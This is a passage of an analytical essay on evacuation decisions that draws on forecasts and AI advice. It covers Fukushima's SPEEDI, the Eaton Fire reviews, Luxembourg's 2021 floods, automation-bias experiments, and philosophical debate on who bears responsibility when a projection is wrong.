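After the accident, Japan set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA reduced SPEEDI to "reference information" in 2013 and confirmed in October 2014 that the system would not be the main guide to evacuation, Kawada reported in *SPEEDI radiation forecasting dropped by NRA as primary alert system*. People told to shelter indoors would leave only if nearby monitoring posts measured high radiation. In 2016 the NRA decided not to use forecasts for these decisions at all, arguing that forecasts were unreliable and that evacuating on an uncertain one could cause confusion and expose people to more radiation.

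This policy makes sense for people who are already indoors. People who leave because of a wrong forecast may be exposed to the plume outdoors, while those who stay inside have some protection and can wait for a reading. A measured dose rate also describes conditions where people live, without any guess about the reactor.

But the instruments can fail too. In March 2011 only one of Fukushima's 24 fixed monitoring posts still worked, according to NAIIC, and the one monitoring vehicle had no fuel. On 12 March a military helicopter landed at a sports park to pick up a monitoring team, but left after ten minutes because the team had not arrived. The ministry did not measure radiation from the air until 25 March. Good measurements did not guarantee quick action either. The government ordered Iitate's residents to leave only on 22 April, weeks after readings and SPEEDI's reconstruction had both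 shown high radiation outside the zone.

The Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023) asks the regulator to reconsider. The council argues that monitoring posts are a weak defence against breathing in radioactive material because they give no warning before the plume arrives. It wants officials to combine forecasts with measurements and to state how uncertain the forecasts are. It also objects that the government lets local authorities use forecasts on their own responsibility without national guidance. That objection seems right whatever one thinks of SPEEDI, because the policy recreates the situation of 2011, when a forecast existed but there was no agreement about who should use it or how. Under this policy, mayors take the blame if they rely on a forecast that proves wrong, and if they ignore one, they may have to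 explain that to residents who saw it online.

### The Eaton Fire and the map the county did not have

The Eaton Fire began in the foothills above Altadena on the evening of 7 January 2025. High winds grounded all aircraft within an hour, so the Los Angeles County Fire Department had to track the fire from the ground, in smoke and darkness.

FireGuard, a National Guard programme, could have given officials another view of the fire. Its specialists use military satellite images to map burning areas about every 15 minutes, at a resolution of around 400 metres. These maps show where the fire already is, so they are not strictly projections. Someone has to add the wind and terrain to estimate which streets the fire will reach next.

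At about 9:30 p.m., the maps showed the fire moving west through the foothills north of Altadena, while it also spread east towards Sierra Madre. Just before midnight, firefighters reported fire west of Lake Avenue, the road that roughly divides east Altadena from west. The first evacuation order for west Altadena came at 3:25 a.m., and some parts received theirs shortly before 6 a.m. Eighteen of the 19 people who died in the fire were found in west Altadena. This sequence comes from Government Technology's *Amid Devastating Fires, Los Angeles County Lacked Mapping Tool*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation.

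The county fire department says it had never heard of FireGuard. The state had offered the data to every local agency since May 2023, and most of the large fire agencies that the reporters contacted were using it. The state fire service (CalFire) and the Angeles National Forest, which shared command of the Eaton Fire with the county, were using it too. According to the department, no agency at the fire passed the data on to it.

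An order at 9:30 p.m. would have given west Altadena almost six more hours, but the maps alone might not have justified one that early. They showed the fire spreading in two directions, and they missed the small fires that embers start ahead of the main front. Shawn Tyrie, whose firm McChrystal Group reviewed the evacuation for the county, did not think the data was good enough to base a decision on by itself, though his firm recommended adopting it. Michael Gollner, the Berkeley fire scientist, said it could have been useful for evacuations, depending on what commanders already knew. Federal officials credit FireGuard with helping to evacuate about 35,000 people during Colorado's Marshall Fire in 2021, when aircraft could not fly for eight hours. A reasonable commander who saw the western edge moving towards Lake Avenue would at least have sent someone to look or warned west Altadena to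 get ready, but nobody issued such a warning there before the order.

### How the reviews disagree

Three reviews of the response appeared in 2026. The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) summarises one that the county's fire chief commissioned from the consultancy Citygate. The Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* covers another, which the Fire Safety Research Institute (FSRI) wrote for California's governor. The Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.'s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026) reports the findings of the third, which the state auditor published on 1 December.

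| | Citygate (May) | FSRI (October) | State auditor (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When fire reached west Altadena | Main front crossed Lake Avenue at about 5:13 a.m., after the order | First emergency call from west of Lake Avenue more than four hours before the order | Nine zones got phone alerts only when fire was within half a mile or already inside |
| How quickly officials reacted | Commanders acted immediately at 2:18 a.m. | More than an hour from reports reaching commanders to the order | In one case, over 40 minutes to confirm the fire's location, and over an hour to send an alert |
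| Verdict | No delay, no misconduct, no evidence of bias | Field reports did not reach commanders, and nobody formally organised evacuation within the command | Late alerts, and one zone whose order was never sent to phones |

The reviewers agree more about how much time passed than about how to describe it. The 67 minutes from 2:18 to 3:25 fit the hour or more given in the other two reviews, but Citygate treats that time as prompt work, while FSRI describes it as part of a breakdown. They also mark the fire's arrival differently, with Citygate counting the main front. FSRI's marker is better for judging an evacuation, because embers had set houses alight hours before the front arrived, and a resident whose roof is burning needs to leave whichever kind of fire lit it.

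FSRI also shows that information came from people on the ground as well as from satellites. More than three hours before the first alert, sheriff's deputies were going door to door in west Altadena and telling people to leave. Around the same time, a paramedic crew there reported embers falling "like snow" and buildings on fire. The crew was not assigned to the Eaton Fire, and its report never reached the people running the response. Those reports described fires that FireGuard would have missed. With FireGuard, the county might have ordered people out earlier, but without the paramedics' reports it would still have been badly informed about the streets where people were dying.

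Earlier accounts said that commanders ignored a suggestion, made around midnight, to extend evacuations west. Citygate could not verify this, and cites a text message showing that the exchange was about Sierra Madre. If Citygate is right, commanders did not reject a warning about west Altadena at that point, though other warnings failed to reach them. *State Audit Says Palisades Fire Alerts Came Too Late* (Canyon News, 2026) reports that the county disagrees with several of the auditor's findings and that the fire department calls parts of the audit inaccurate.

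The state attorney general's civil-rights investigation into the response in west Altadena, a historically Black neighbourhood, appears to have published no findings yet. Citygate said it found no evidence of bias, but that is not conclusive, because the department under investigation commissioned its work and treatment can be unequal without anyone intending it. According to the state audit, alerts were also late in wealthy Pacific Palisades, where three zones never received one, so lateness alone cannot show discrimination. Investigators would need to explain why east Altadena received alerts so much earlier than west Altadena, and whether the fire's path accounts for the difference.

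### Luxembourg: waiting for the formal threshold

In mid-July 2021 a slow-moving storm flooded parts of western Europe. The floods killed more than 130 people in Germany's Ahr valley. They killed nobody in Luxembourg but were the costliest disaster in the country's history. The European Flood Awareness System, which runs many weather forecasts through a physical model of Europe's rivers, began notifying authorities about the Rhine basin on 10 July, four days before the worst of the rain. Most of Luxembourg drains into the Rhine through the Moselle. Only participating authorities, not residents, could see the system's live forecasts.

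In a 2025 paper, Jeff Da Costa of the University of Reading and colleagues studied Luxembourg's response. They found that strong early signals did not consistently lead to timely warnings or coordinated protection. They attributed this less to poor forecasts than to procedures that waited for formal thresholds and to responsibilities split between agencies. Officials with a worrying forecast had no agreed step to take until conditions met the official criterion.

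A threshold protects the public from an official's whims, and Luxembourg's officials could fairly say that they followed theirs, but using the same threshold for every action can delay precautions that are worth taking earlier. Suppose that putting crews on standby and clearing drains costs €10,000 and would prevent €200,000 of damage if a flood came. By the cost-loss rule, this is worth doing at any probability above 10,000/200,000, or 5%. Evacuating the town might be worth it only above 30%. If the procedure permits nothing until the forecast reaches 30%, then at 20% the crews stay at home, and the town gives up an expected saving of 0.2 × €200,000 − €10,000, or €30,000. Waiting also leaves crews less time to prepare if an evacuation later proves justified.

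The early forecasts could have justified calling in staff and telling residents to move cars and belongings, but they could not have shown officials which streets to clear. The European system worked in squares 5 km across at the time, too coarse to pick out a particular small valley. It is hard to know how much damage these precautions would have prevented, or how many similar forecasts in earlier years were not followed by floods.

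### When is it a fault not to use a projection?

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was predictable. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published an experiment about whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Of the participants who judged the question in advance, three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions. Others were told that the city had taken none and that the flood had come, and most of them judged the city negligent. A reviewer looking at a FireGuard map from 9:30 p.m. also knows what happened next. The reviewer can guard against this bias by asking what officials would have done if they had followed the same tool on every similar night. If acting on every such map would have meant evacuating towns needlessly dozens of times, the commanders' caution looks more reasonable.

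People have less excuse for a decision that looks wrong in hindsight if they could have had the information and did not look for it. The philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, because he had not read the journal that warned against this. He does his best with what he knows when he treats the baby, but he was at fault earlier for not reading the journal. Philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the blindness. The Eaton Fire commanders may be like this doctor. They could not consult a map they had never heard of, so Citygate may be right about their conduct that night, but that leaves open whether the department was at fault in the years before.

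An American court dealt with a similar failure in 1932, in the *T.J. Hooper* case. Two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Their captains had no working radios and missed a forecast that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because radios were cheap and a whole industry can be slow to adopt a necessary precaution. Los Angeles County is in a weaker position than those owners, since most of the big agencies around it already had FireGuard.

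Officials cannot be at fault for every unused source, however. Tyrie points out that a command post could display countless sources of data, and someone has to make decisions with them in the moment. The duty to obtain a tool is strongest when it fills a gap that officials can foresee. Fire departments know that strong winds spread fires and ground aircraft, so they are likely to lose their view from the air in the worst fires. A department with no other way to see the fire in those conditions has failed to plan, even if FireGuard is not the best answer.

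Having a projection creates a duty to consider it, but not a duty to follow it. A commander who had looked at the maps, judged them too coarse and sent an engine to check Lake Avenue would have done nothing wrong, even if the engine had come back too late. Officials who dismissed SPEEDI because it did not give doses did worse. They never asked whether it could help with timing, which a town already evacuating most needed to know.

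The confusion of the first four days explains much of the failure in Japan. Officials were dealing with an earthquake, a tsunami and several failing reactors at once, and nobody had told them who was responsible for SPEEDI. The ministry and agencies that had run drills with the system for years are more to blame, since they never decided what to do if the release data failed. Keeping the runs secret into late April is even harder to excuse. By then the agencies had time to explain what the maps did and did not show, and fear of confusing people is a poor reason to leave them uninformed. In Luxembourg, an official who followed the procedure is less at fault than the people who wrote it without any early steps. Those people have much less excuse if they leave it unchanged after 2021.

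Often nobody can tell whether an earlier warning would have saved a particular person. The auditor did not conclude that late alerts caused any of the deaths in Pacific Palisades. FSRI goes a little further about west Altadena, saying that the circumstances of several deaths suggest people may not have known how close the fire was. A family that wants to hold officials responsible for causing a death needs evidence about that house on that night. But survivors in west Altadena do not need such evidence to complain that their neighbours' reports of fire reached somebody in authority hours before a warning reached them.

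## Do human decision-makers judge a machine's advice or simply follow it?

IDR4M suggests alert levels and Ladris Prime suggests evacuation sequences, but with both systems a person still issues the order. This protects residents from a bad suggestion only if that person would notice it and reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alarm, against other available evidence. It can lead an official to evacuate the wrong street because the software marked it (an error of commission), or to fail to act on calls reporting water in the road because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). People can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative.

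### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on evacuation, in which 26 volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for half of the volunteers it performed badly on the way, for instance by entering the wrong room and driving in circles. While each volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

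Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) also reports smaller trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. Some volunteers followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

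Most of these volunteers may have acted reasonably. A machine that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still give correct directions to an exit, and people in a university experiment can assume that nobody wants to hurt them. Those who headed for the dark room are harder to defend, because they could see the problem.

People were much more selective in computer simulations. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual emergency in which a robot either led participants to an exit or pointed them towards another robot further on.

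| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Robot had made a mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

The crowd discouraged people from following the robot more than the robot's mistake did. These people were weighing the machine's advice against other evidence, as an official might if neighbouring towns were already evacuating.

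In a later experiment in a real building, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning their 112 subjects (*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, 2023). About 95% followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition step by step, in which 12 of 14 people followed the robot. That robot had made no mistake beforehand, so the result supports the finding that people follow guide robots but does not retest whether they do so after seeing one fail.

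*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. This could explain why volunteers in smoke followed a faulty robot while people at a screen did not. But the experiments differed in other ways, such as whether a robot was physically there, so danger may not be the reason.

### Approving the only option

The people in the smoke were deciding for themselves, while an official approves a recommendation on behalf of others. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the official's task by asking 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe,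 leaving some people all six to choose from and others four, two or one. It always left the correct action available, except in the last flight, which the researchers designed to crash whatever anyone did.

As expected, people with one option made faster and better decisions than everyone else, since the only button they could press was the right one. More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six. Those with one option also felt less responsible for the crash, less sure they had understood the situation, and less as though they had caused the outcome. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt.

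Because the AI was right in the first nine flights, the experiment cannot show whether people given a single option would have caught a bad recommendation. They rejected the AI's recommendation in 22 of about 700 decisions. The participants were also novices, and no real drone crashed. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were or how carefully they checked.

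Still, a fire commander who can only approve or decline a recommended evacuation sequence is much like the people with one button. If she feels less responsible, she may be right, because she has less control. The law or the public may still blame her, which would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system she barely controlled. The drone study also suggests that extra options help only if they are real ones, so a second evacuation sequence that no sensible commander would choose would not give her more control.

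### Rejecting good advice

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. In later experiments, the researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A mayor who can adjust a suggested alert level may therefore be more willing to use the system, though this would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

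Rejecting a machine's advice can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail, then received advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of all rounds analysed, and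 the cadets in 3.9%. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18% and 8%, according to the study's statistical model.

The study also reports that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%, but these figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 702 people did five easy rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 analyzed. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Since the study defined following advice as changing one's answer, participants who answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

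The comparison of wrong answers does not have this problem, because someone who switched to the AI's wrong answer did follow it. The cadets' advantage could come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the researchers surveyed the cadets three years after the public, and the cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which makes skill a less likely explanation.

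Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, while the description had little effect on the public. It is sensible to consider testing, but in this experiment the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. An official who trusts a vendor's claim of extensive testing could be misled in the same way.

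### When each mistake is more likely

People tend to follow wrong advice when checking it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI if the correction took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI. Time pressure also makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) summarises an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25.

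A good track record also makes people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Town staff who have used the same flood model successfully for ten years may therefore be the least likely to notice when it fails.

Shams, in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, a doctoral student's review of 27 works, cites research showing that operators are less willing to rely on a system after it fails at something they find easy. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) adds that aversion is often stronger when the stakes are high or the question is an ethical one. By that account, the volunteers in the smoke should have abandoned the robot, which had just failed at an easy task. They may have followed it anyway because they had no time and no better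 idea of where to go. This explanation also fits the virtual emergency, where seeing a crowd gave people another idea of where to go.

### Are people better at these decisions than machines?

Following a machine's advice is a mistake only when the person would have done better without it. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system with people who had experience of disasters as victims, volunteers or stakeholders. The system answered five questions in a fixed order: whether a social media post was informative about a disaster, what kind of help the post concerned, and how much damage appeared in the post, in satellite images and in drone images. At each step, one AI model gave each answer a confidence score, and another chose an answer or asked for more data. Dcruz and colleagues report that the system was 38.93% more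 accurate than the human participants, and 60.94% more stable in making accurate decisions than AI without the fixed steps.

None of these tasks involved deciding whether to evacuate anyone. The people also worked without the AI's scores, so the study did not test whether an official using the system would do better than either alone. It counted answers as right if they matched existing labels, and Dcruz and colleagues acknowledge that the crowd workers who labelled the posts were sometimes unreliable. Dcruz and colleagues also changed the posts' "mild damage" label to "little or no damage", so a volunteer who thought a mildly damaged house needed help could have been marked wrong for making a different value judgement from the developers.

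Professional forecasters provide better evidence that people can improve on a machine. In 2014 David Novak and colleagues compared two decades of rainfall forecasts by staff at the US Weather Prediction Center with those of the physics-based models the staff used. For forecasts of an inch or more of rain the next day, the staff improved on two American models by 20% to 40%, and on ECMWF's model by 5% to 15%. They did not beat the best statistically corrected ensemble. These forecasters find out every day whether they were right, whereas a mayor may order one evacuation in a career and so has far less chance to learn when to overrule a model.

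Forecasters do not seem to accept AI uncritically. In 2024 Mariana Cains and colleagues published interviews with 16 US National Weather Service forecasters about AI guidance on hail and storm type, and found that they came to trust a new tool gradually. A study of how forecasters use such a tool during a dangerous storm would be more useful, since interviews only record what they say about it.

### Chatbots in the emergency office

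Emergency managers are already using AI with much less preparation. Grist reported in October 2026 that most of their agencies do not permit generative AI, but that experts believe many staff use it anyway, often through personal or free accounts. When staff ignore a ban, their agency has no record of what they asked or who checked the answer.

One mistake involved Hurricane Isaias, which struck the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. An emergency manager in an Alabama county wanted people to focus on the local risk, so he asked a chatbot for help. He published an incorrect graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the coast, according to Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who heard about it from a meteorologist. "It did what he wanted it to do," she told Grist. A person who asks for a picture of a danger he already believes in has little reason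 to look for faults in it, which is a different problem from trusting an unwelcome forecast too readily.

Forecast offices have made similar mistakes. In January 2026 the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind map of part of Idaho that included the invented towns of "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the office had used AI to draw the base map. The wind forecast may have been sound, but the error, which any local could spot, may have made readers trust it less. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, told Mellen he did not think the service would have used generative AI for a forecast with direct effects on public safety, though the county in Alabama used it for a hurricane nine months later.

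In May 2026 DeKalb County, Georgia, released a map of suspected arsons that showed roads in the wrong places. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Is it AI?* (2026) reports that experts thought the errors were typical of AI but could not be sure, and that the county would not confirm AI had been used. The fire chief apologised and promised to discuss how staff review such material. One of the experts, Pascal Van Hentenryck, said people tend to trust an annotated map because it looks human-made.

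In all three cases, someone in an office presumably looked at the image before publishing it, but outsiders noticed the problem. A meteorologist raised the alarm in Alabama, the newspaper questioned DeKalb's map, and the weather service deleted its post on the day The Washington Post asked about it. Nobody knows how often staff catch such errors before publication, because those images never become news.

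Chatbots can also improve alerts that people write in a hurry. Grist gave the disaster researcher Jeannette Sutton a real flood alert from a New Mexico county that ordered people to evacuate but left out who was sending it and where the water was. Sutton ran it through software from EM1, a company that had used her research to train its model. The new version named the county, warned people not to drive through floodwater and left blanks for the flooded place and the area to evacuate. The blanks are a good safeguard because an official has to know where the flood is to fill them in, whereas someone can publish a finished graphic like the one in Alabama without knowing anything about the hazard. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none yet uses it to automate severe-weather alerts.

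### How far do the experiments carry over to a real evacuation?

Experimenters have mostly tested errors of commission, while Higashine's late evacuation order was closer to an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. The laboratory results may therefore understate the danger of a system that gives no warning.

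Participants in these experiments also had only seconds to decide, while the staff in Katori had hours between seeing IDR4M's projection and telling older residents to leave. The staff could look at the sky, phone a neighbouring town and argue with one another. The experiments are more relevant to a commander facing a fast wildfire, although she works with a team and most participants worked alone. A team may catch more errors than one person, or it may miss them because each member assumes that somebody else has checked.

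Wagner warns that laboratory results may not show how people react in a real emergency. Simulations are easy to run but may not frighten anyone, and his group has had mixed success confirming their results with physical experiments. He thinks fear can impair judgement. Yet Nayyar and colleagues, including Wagner, say that most people in emergencies move calmly to an exit and follow directions. If so, fear may matter less than he suggests.

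The experiments suggest that people often accept wrong advice, even when they could check it, and do so more when rushed. We don't know how often officials would make the same mistake in an evacuation, so we can't assume that a figure such as 18% applies to mayors.

### Does a required sign-off add judgement?

Requiring an official to sign off on a machine's recommendations can make decisions worse. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations to evacuate or stay, and 100 are wrong. An official catches 30 of the wrong ones but also overrules 5% of the 900 right ones, so she corrects 30 decisions and makes 45 right ones wrong. If better software gets only 20 wrong and she overrules right and wrong recommendations at the same rates, she corrects 6 decisions and makes 49 right ones wrong.

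Counting errors in this way ignores how much harm each one does. In the invented town, failing to evacuate before a flood causes 78 more deaths than evacuating, and a needless evacuation causes 2. If the official's 6 corrections all turn a missed flood into an evacuation, and her 49 mistakes are all needless evacuations, she prevents 468 deaths and causes 98. But if just 7 of her mistakes are cancelled evacuations before real floods, those alone cause 546 deaths. Whether requiring her approval helps depends heavily on which kind of mistake she tends to make, and few towns could know that.

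*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green, examines 41 such policies and makes a broader case against relying on sign-offs. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. In earlier experiments on lending and pretrial release, he and Yiling Chen had found that people struggled to judge when an algorithm was accurate and did not adjust their reliance accordingly. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it reassures the public and so makes flawed tools look legitimate. It also shifts blame from the agencies and companies that chose the tool to the employee who used it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

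One reply is that oversight fails when agencies arrange it badly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an overseer can be effective if she has the power to change the outcome, understands enough of the situation, can control her own behaviour and has the right intentions. An official with only one button to press has no power to change the outcome. Faas and colleagues, including Sterz, add that a law should not count a choice between one sensible option and several useless ones as oversight.

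Another reply is that people in the loop do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that a human may also be there to give reasons, to treat the people affected with respect or to take responsibility, and that laws should state which of these roles the human is meant to fill. Residents told to leave home need somebody who can explain why and listen to objections. An official can do this even if she never improves on the model's forecast, but in that case the town should not claim that her approval makes the forecast safer to rely on.

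Neither reply refutes Green, who does not object to human involvement as such. The cadets and the weather forecasters show that some people can do better than his argument might suggest, but they had training or constant feedback, which most mayors lack. He therefore seems right that an agency should have to show that its overseers catch errors. This matters most when an official receives one recommendation and has only minutes to decide. She will usually follow it, and requiring her signature will not change that. She can contribute more when she has a few hours and has information the model lacks, such as that the hospital's buses have not arrived or that a stream without a gauge is rising.

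## Who is responsible when people relied on a projection that was wrong?

Suppose a flood model gives the invented town from the cost-loss example a 1% chance of flooding. The regional forecaster passes the figure on, and the mayor tells nobody to leave. The river floods overnight and 100 people die. The mayor applied the cost-loss rule correctly, because 1% is below the town's threshold. The families will still ask whether to blame the mayor, the council that pays for the river gauges, the forecaster, or the vendor that sold the model. Some philosophers think that when a learning machine is involved, it is possible that nobody is to blame.

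### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as the conditions for moral blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. Ignorance excuses her only if it is not her own fault. The mayor had control because she could have sounded the siren at any hour, so whether she is to blame depends on what she should have known.

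Matthias thinks responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on its operating manual, which describes what the machine does when used properly and so gives the user control over it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode. If a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole because its operator on Earth could not see through a sandstorm, Matthias would blame no one, and society would bear the cost.

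### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias then supposes that the Mars vehicle steers itself, having learned from pictures of the ground it has crossed which terrain is safe. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no wrong command, and the programmer can reply that the vehicle learned its mistake on Mars. The argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge.
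2. Nobody can fully predict or control what a machine does if it learns its own rules.
3. So its makers and users do not deserve blame for harm that results from what it learned.
4. The machine does not deserve blame either.
5. So nobody does.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that machines cannot deserve blame. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict its choices, or the commander, who did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because punishment has to make the offender suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions but cannot fully answer for them.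 He holds that a war is just only if somebody can rightly answer for the deaths in it, so he thinks using these weapons would be wrong. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that some machines can deserve blame, but nobody has made a serious case for blaming a flood model.

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) distinguishes two people who may be missing after a machine causes harm, someone to pay compensation and someone who deserves punishment. The law can make companies liable for compensation without fault, or a public insurance fund can pay. Danaher limits deserved punishment to people who intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. He cites evidence that people tend to see someone's intentions behind events, and that they will punish wrongdoers even when doing so leaves them worse off. If nobody deserves punishment, they will look for a culprit and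 not find one. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies that the intuitions behind this wish to punish are unreliable, in which case leaving it unsatisfied wrongs nobody. Leaving it unsatisfied could still be dangerous, because a grieving town may blame the mayor whether or not she deserves it.

The argument's weak point is its inference that no one is to blame for an error no one could predict. A drunk driver cannot predict which pedestrian he will hit, yet he deserves blame because he knew he was putting people in danger. Matthias considers a version of this objection in a footnote, where he says that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible for one. That is true of a single error, but people can be responsible for accepting a known risk of errors. A mayor who keeps people at home because a calibrated forecast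 gives a 1% chance of disaster is responsible for taking that chance, though she may have had good reason to take it.

### A projection advises, and an official acts

These philosophers worry about machines that act by themselves, while a projection usually only informs somebody who acts. Danaher accepts that tools under human control, such as remotely piloted drones, leave no gap. He grades a machine's autonomy by how much it can do on its own and in how many settings. A landmine scores very low because it can only explode under pressure. By that measure, a flood map has no autonomy, and a gauge that sounds a siren at a fixed water level has about as much as a landmine. Whoever chose the level is responsible for when the siren sounds.

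Flood and weather models also tend not to learn while in use, and that kind of learning troubled Matthias most. Developers usually train a model and then run a fixed version, which a town can have tested before relying on it. Physical models such as SPEEDI do not learn at all.

There can still be a gap in responsibility when a system only gives advice. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who relies on an AI display to tell friends from enemies, and asks whether we could still blame the pilot if the display were wrong. The mayor is in a similar position. She made the decision, but at ten at night she had no way to check the figure she based it on.

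The official could not have checked a human hydrologist's figure either. But a careless hydrologist would be to blame for a wrong figure, and a model cannot be careless, so a town that replaces the expert with a model has one fewer person who might be at fault. Investigators then have to look at the people who built, bought and tested the model, and those people may have done their jobs well even if the model fails on a particular night.

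Even then, Sparrow's conclusion would not carry over to floods. In war, one side inflicts the deaths, and it can choose not to use a weapon that nobody answers for. A flood kills people whether or not the town has a model. If officials refused to use the best available forecast because there might be nobody to blame for its errors, the families' question would be easier to answer, but more people would die.

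### Tracing blame to earlier choices

One way to deny the responsibility gap is to look further back in time. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates one. His later paper *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes demanding answers as one way people locate responsibility. Peter Königs grants that gaps may occur, but only where the harm is "not due to carelessness or malice". If a manufacturer or operator was negligent, he says, the machine's autonomy is no excuse.

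Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies to Königs that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do, so engineers cannot be called careless about its particular decisions. He also thinks it makes no sense to admit that a gap exists without being troubled by it, since being able to assign responsibility is good. But Champagne uses "autonomy" to mean something close to free will, which no flood model has, so his reply does not weaken Königs's position as it applies to projections.

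Small faults may not add up to a large one. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that theories let us assign and the amount we strongly intuit somebody should bear. Suppose the vendor tested its model on nine rivers when twelve would have been better, the forecaster skipped a routine comparison, and the mayor did not read an appendix. Each did something slightly wrong, and 100 people died. If people deserve blame only in proportion to their own fault, the families can criticise all three, but nobody's wrongdoing seems to match the loss.

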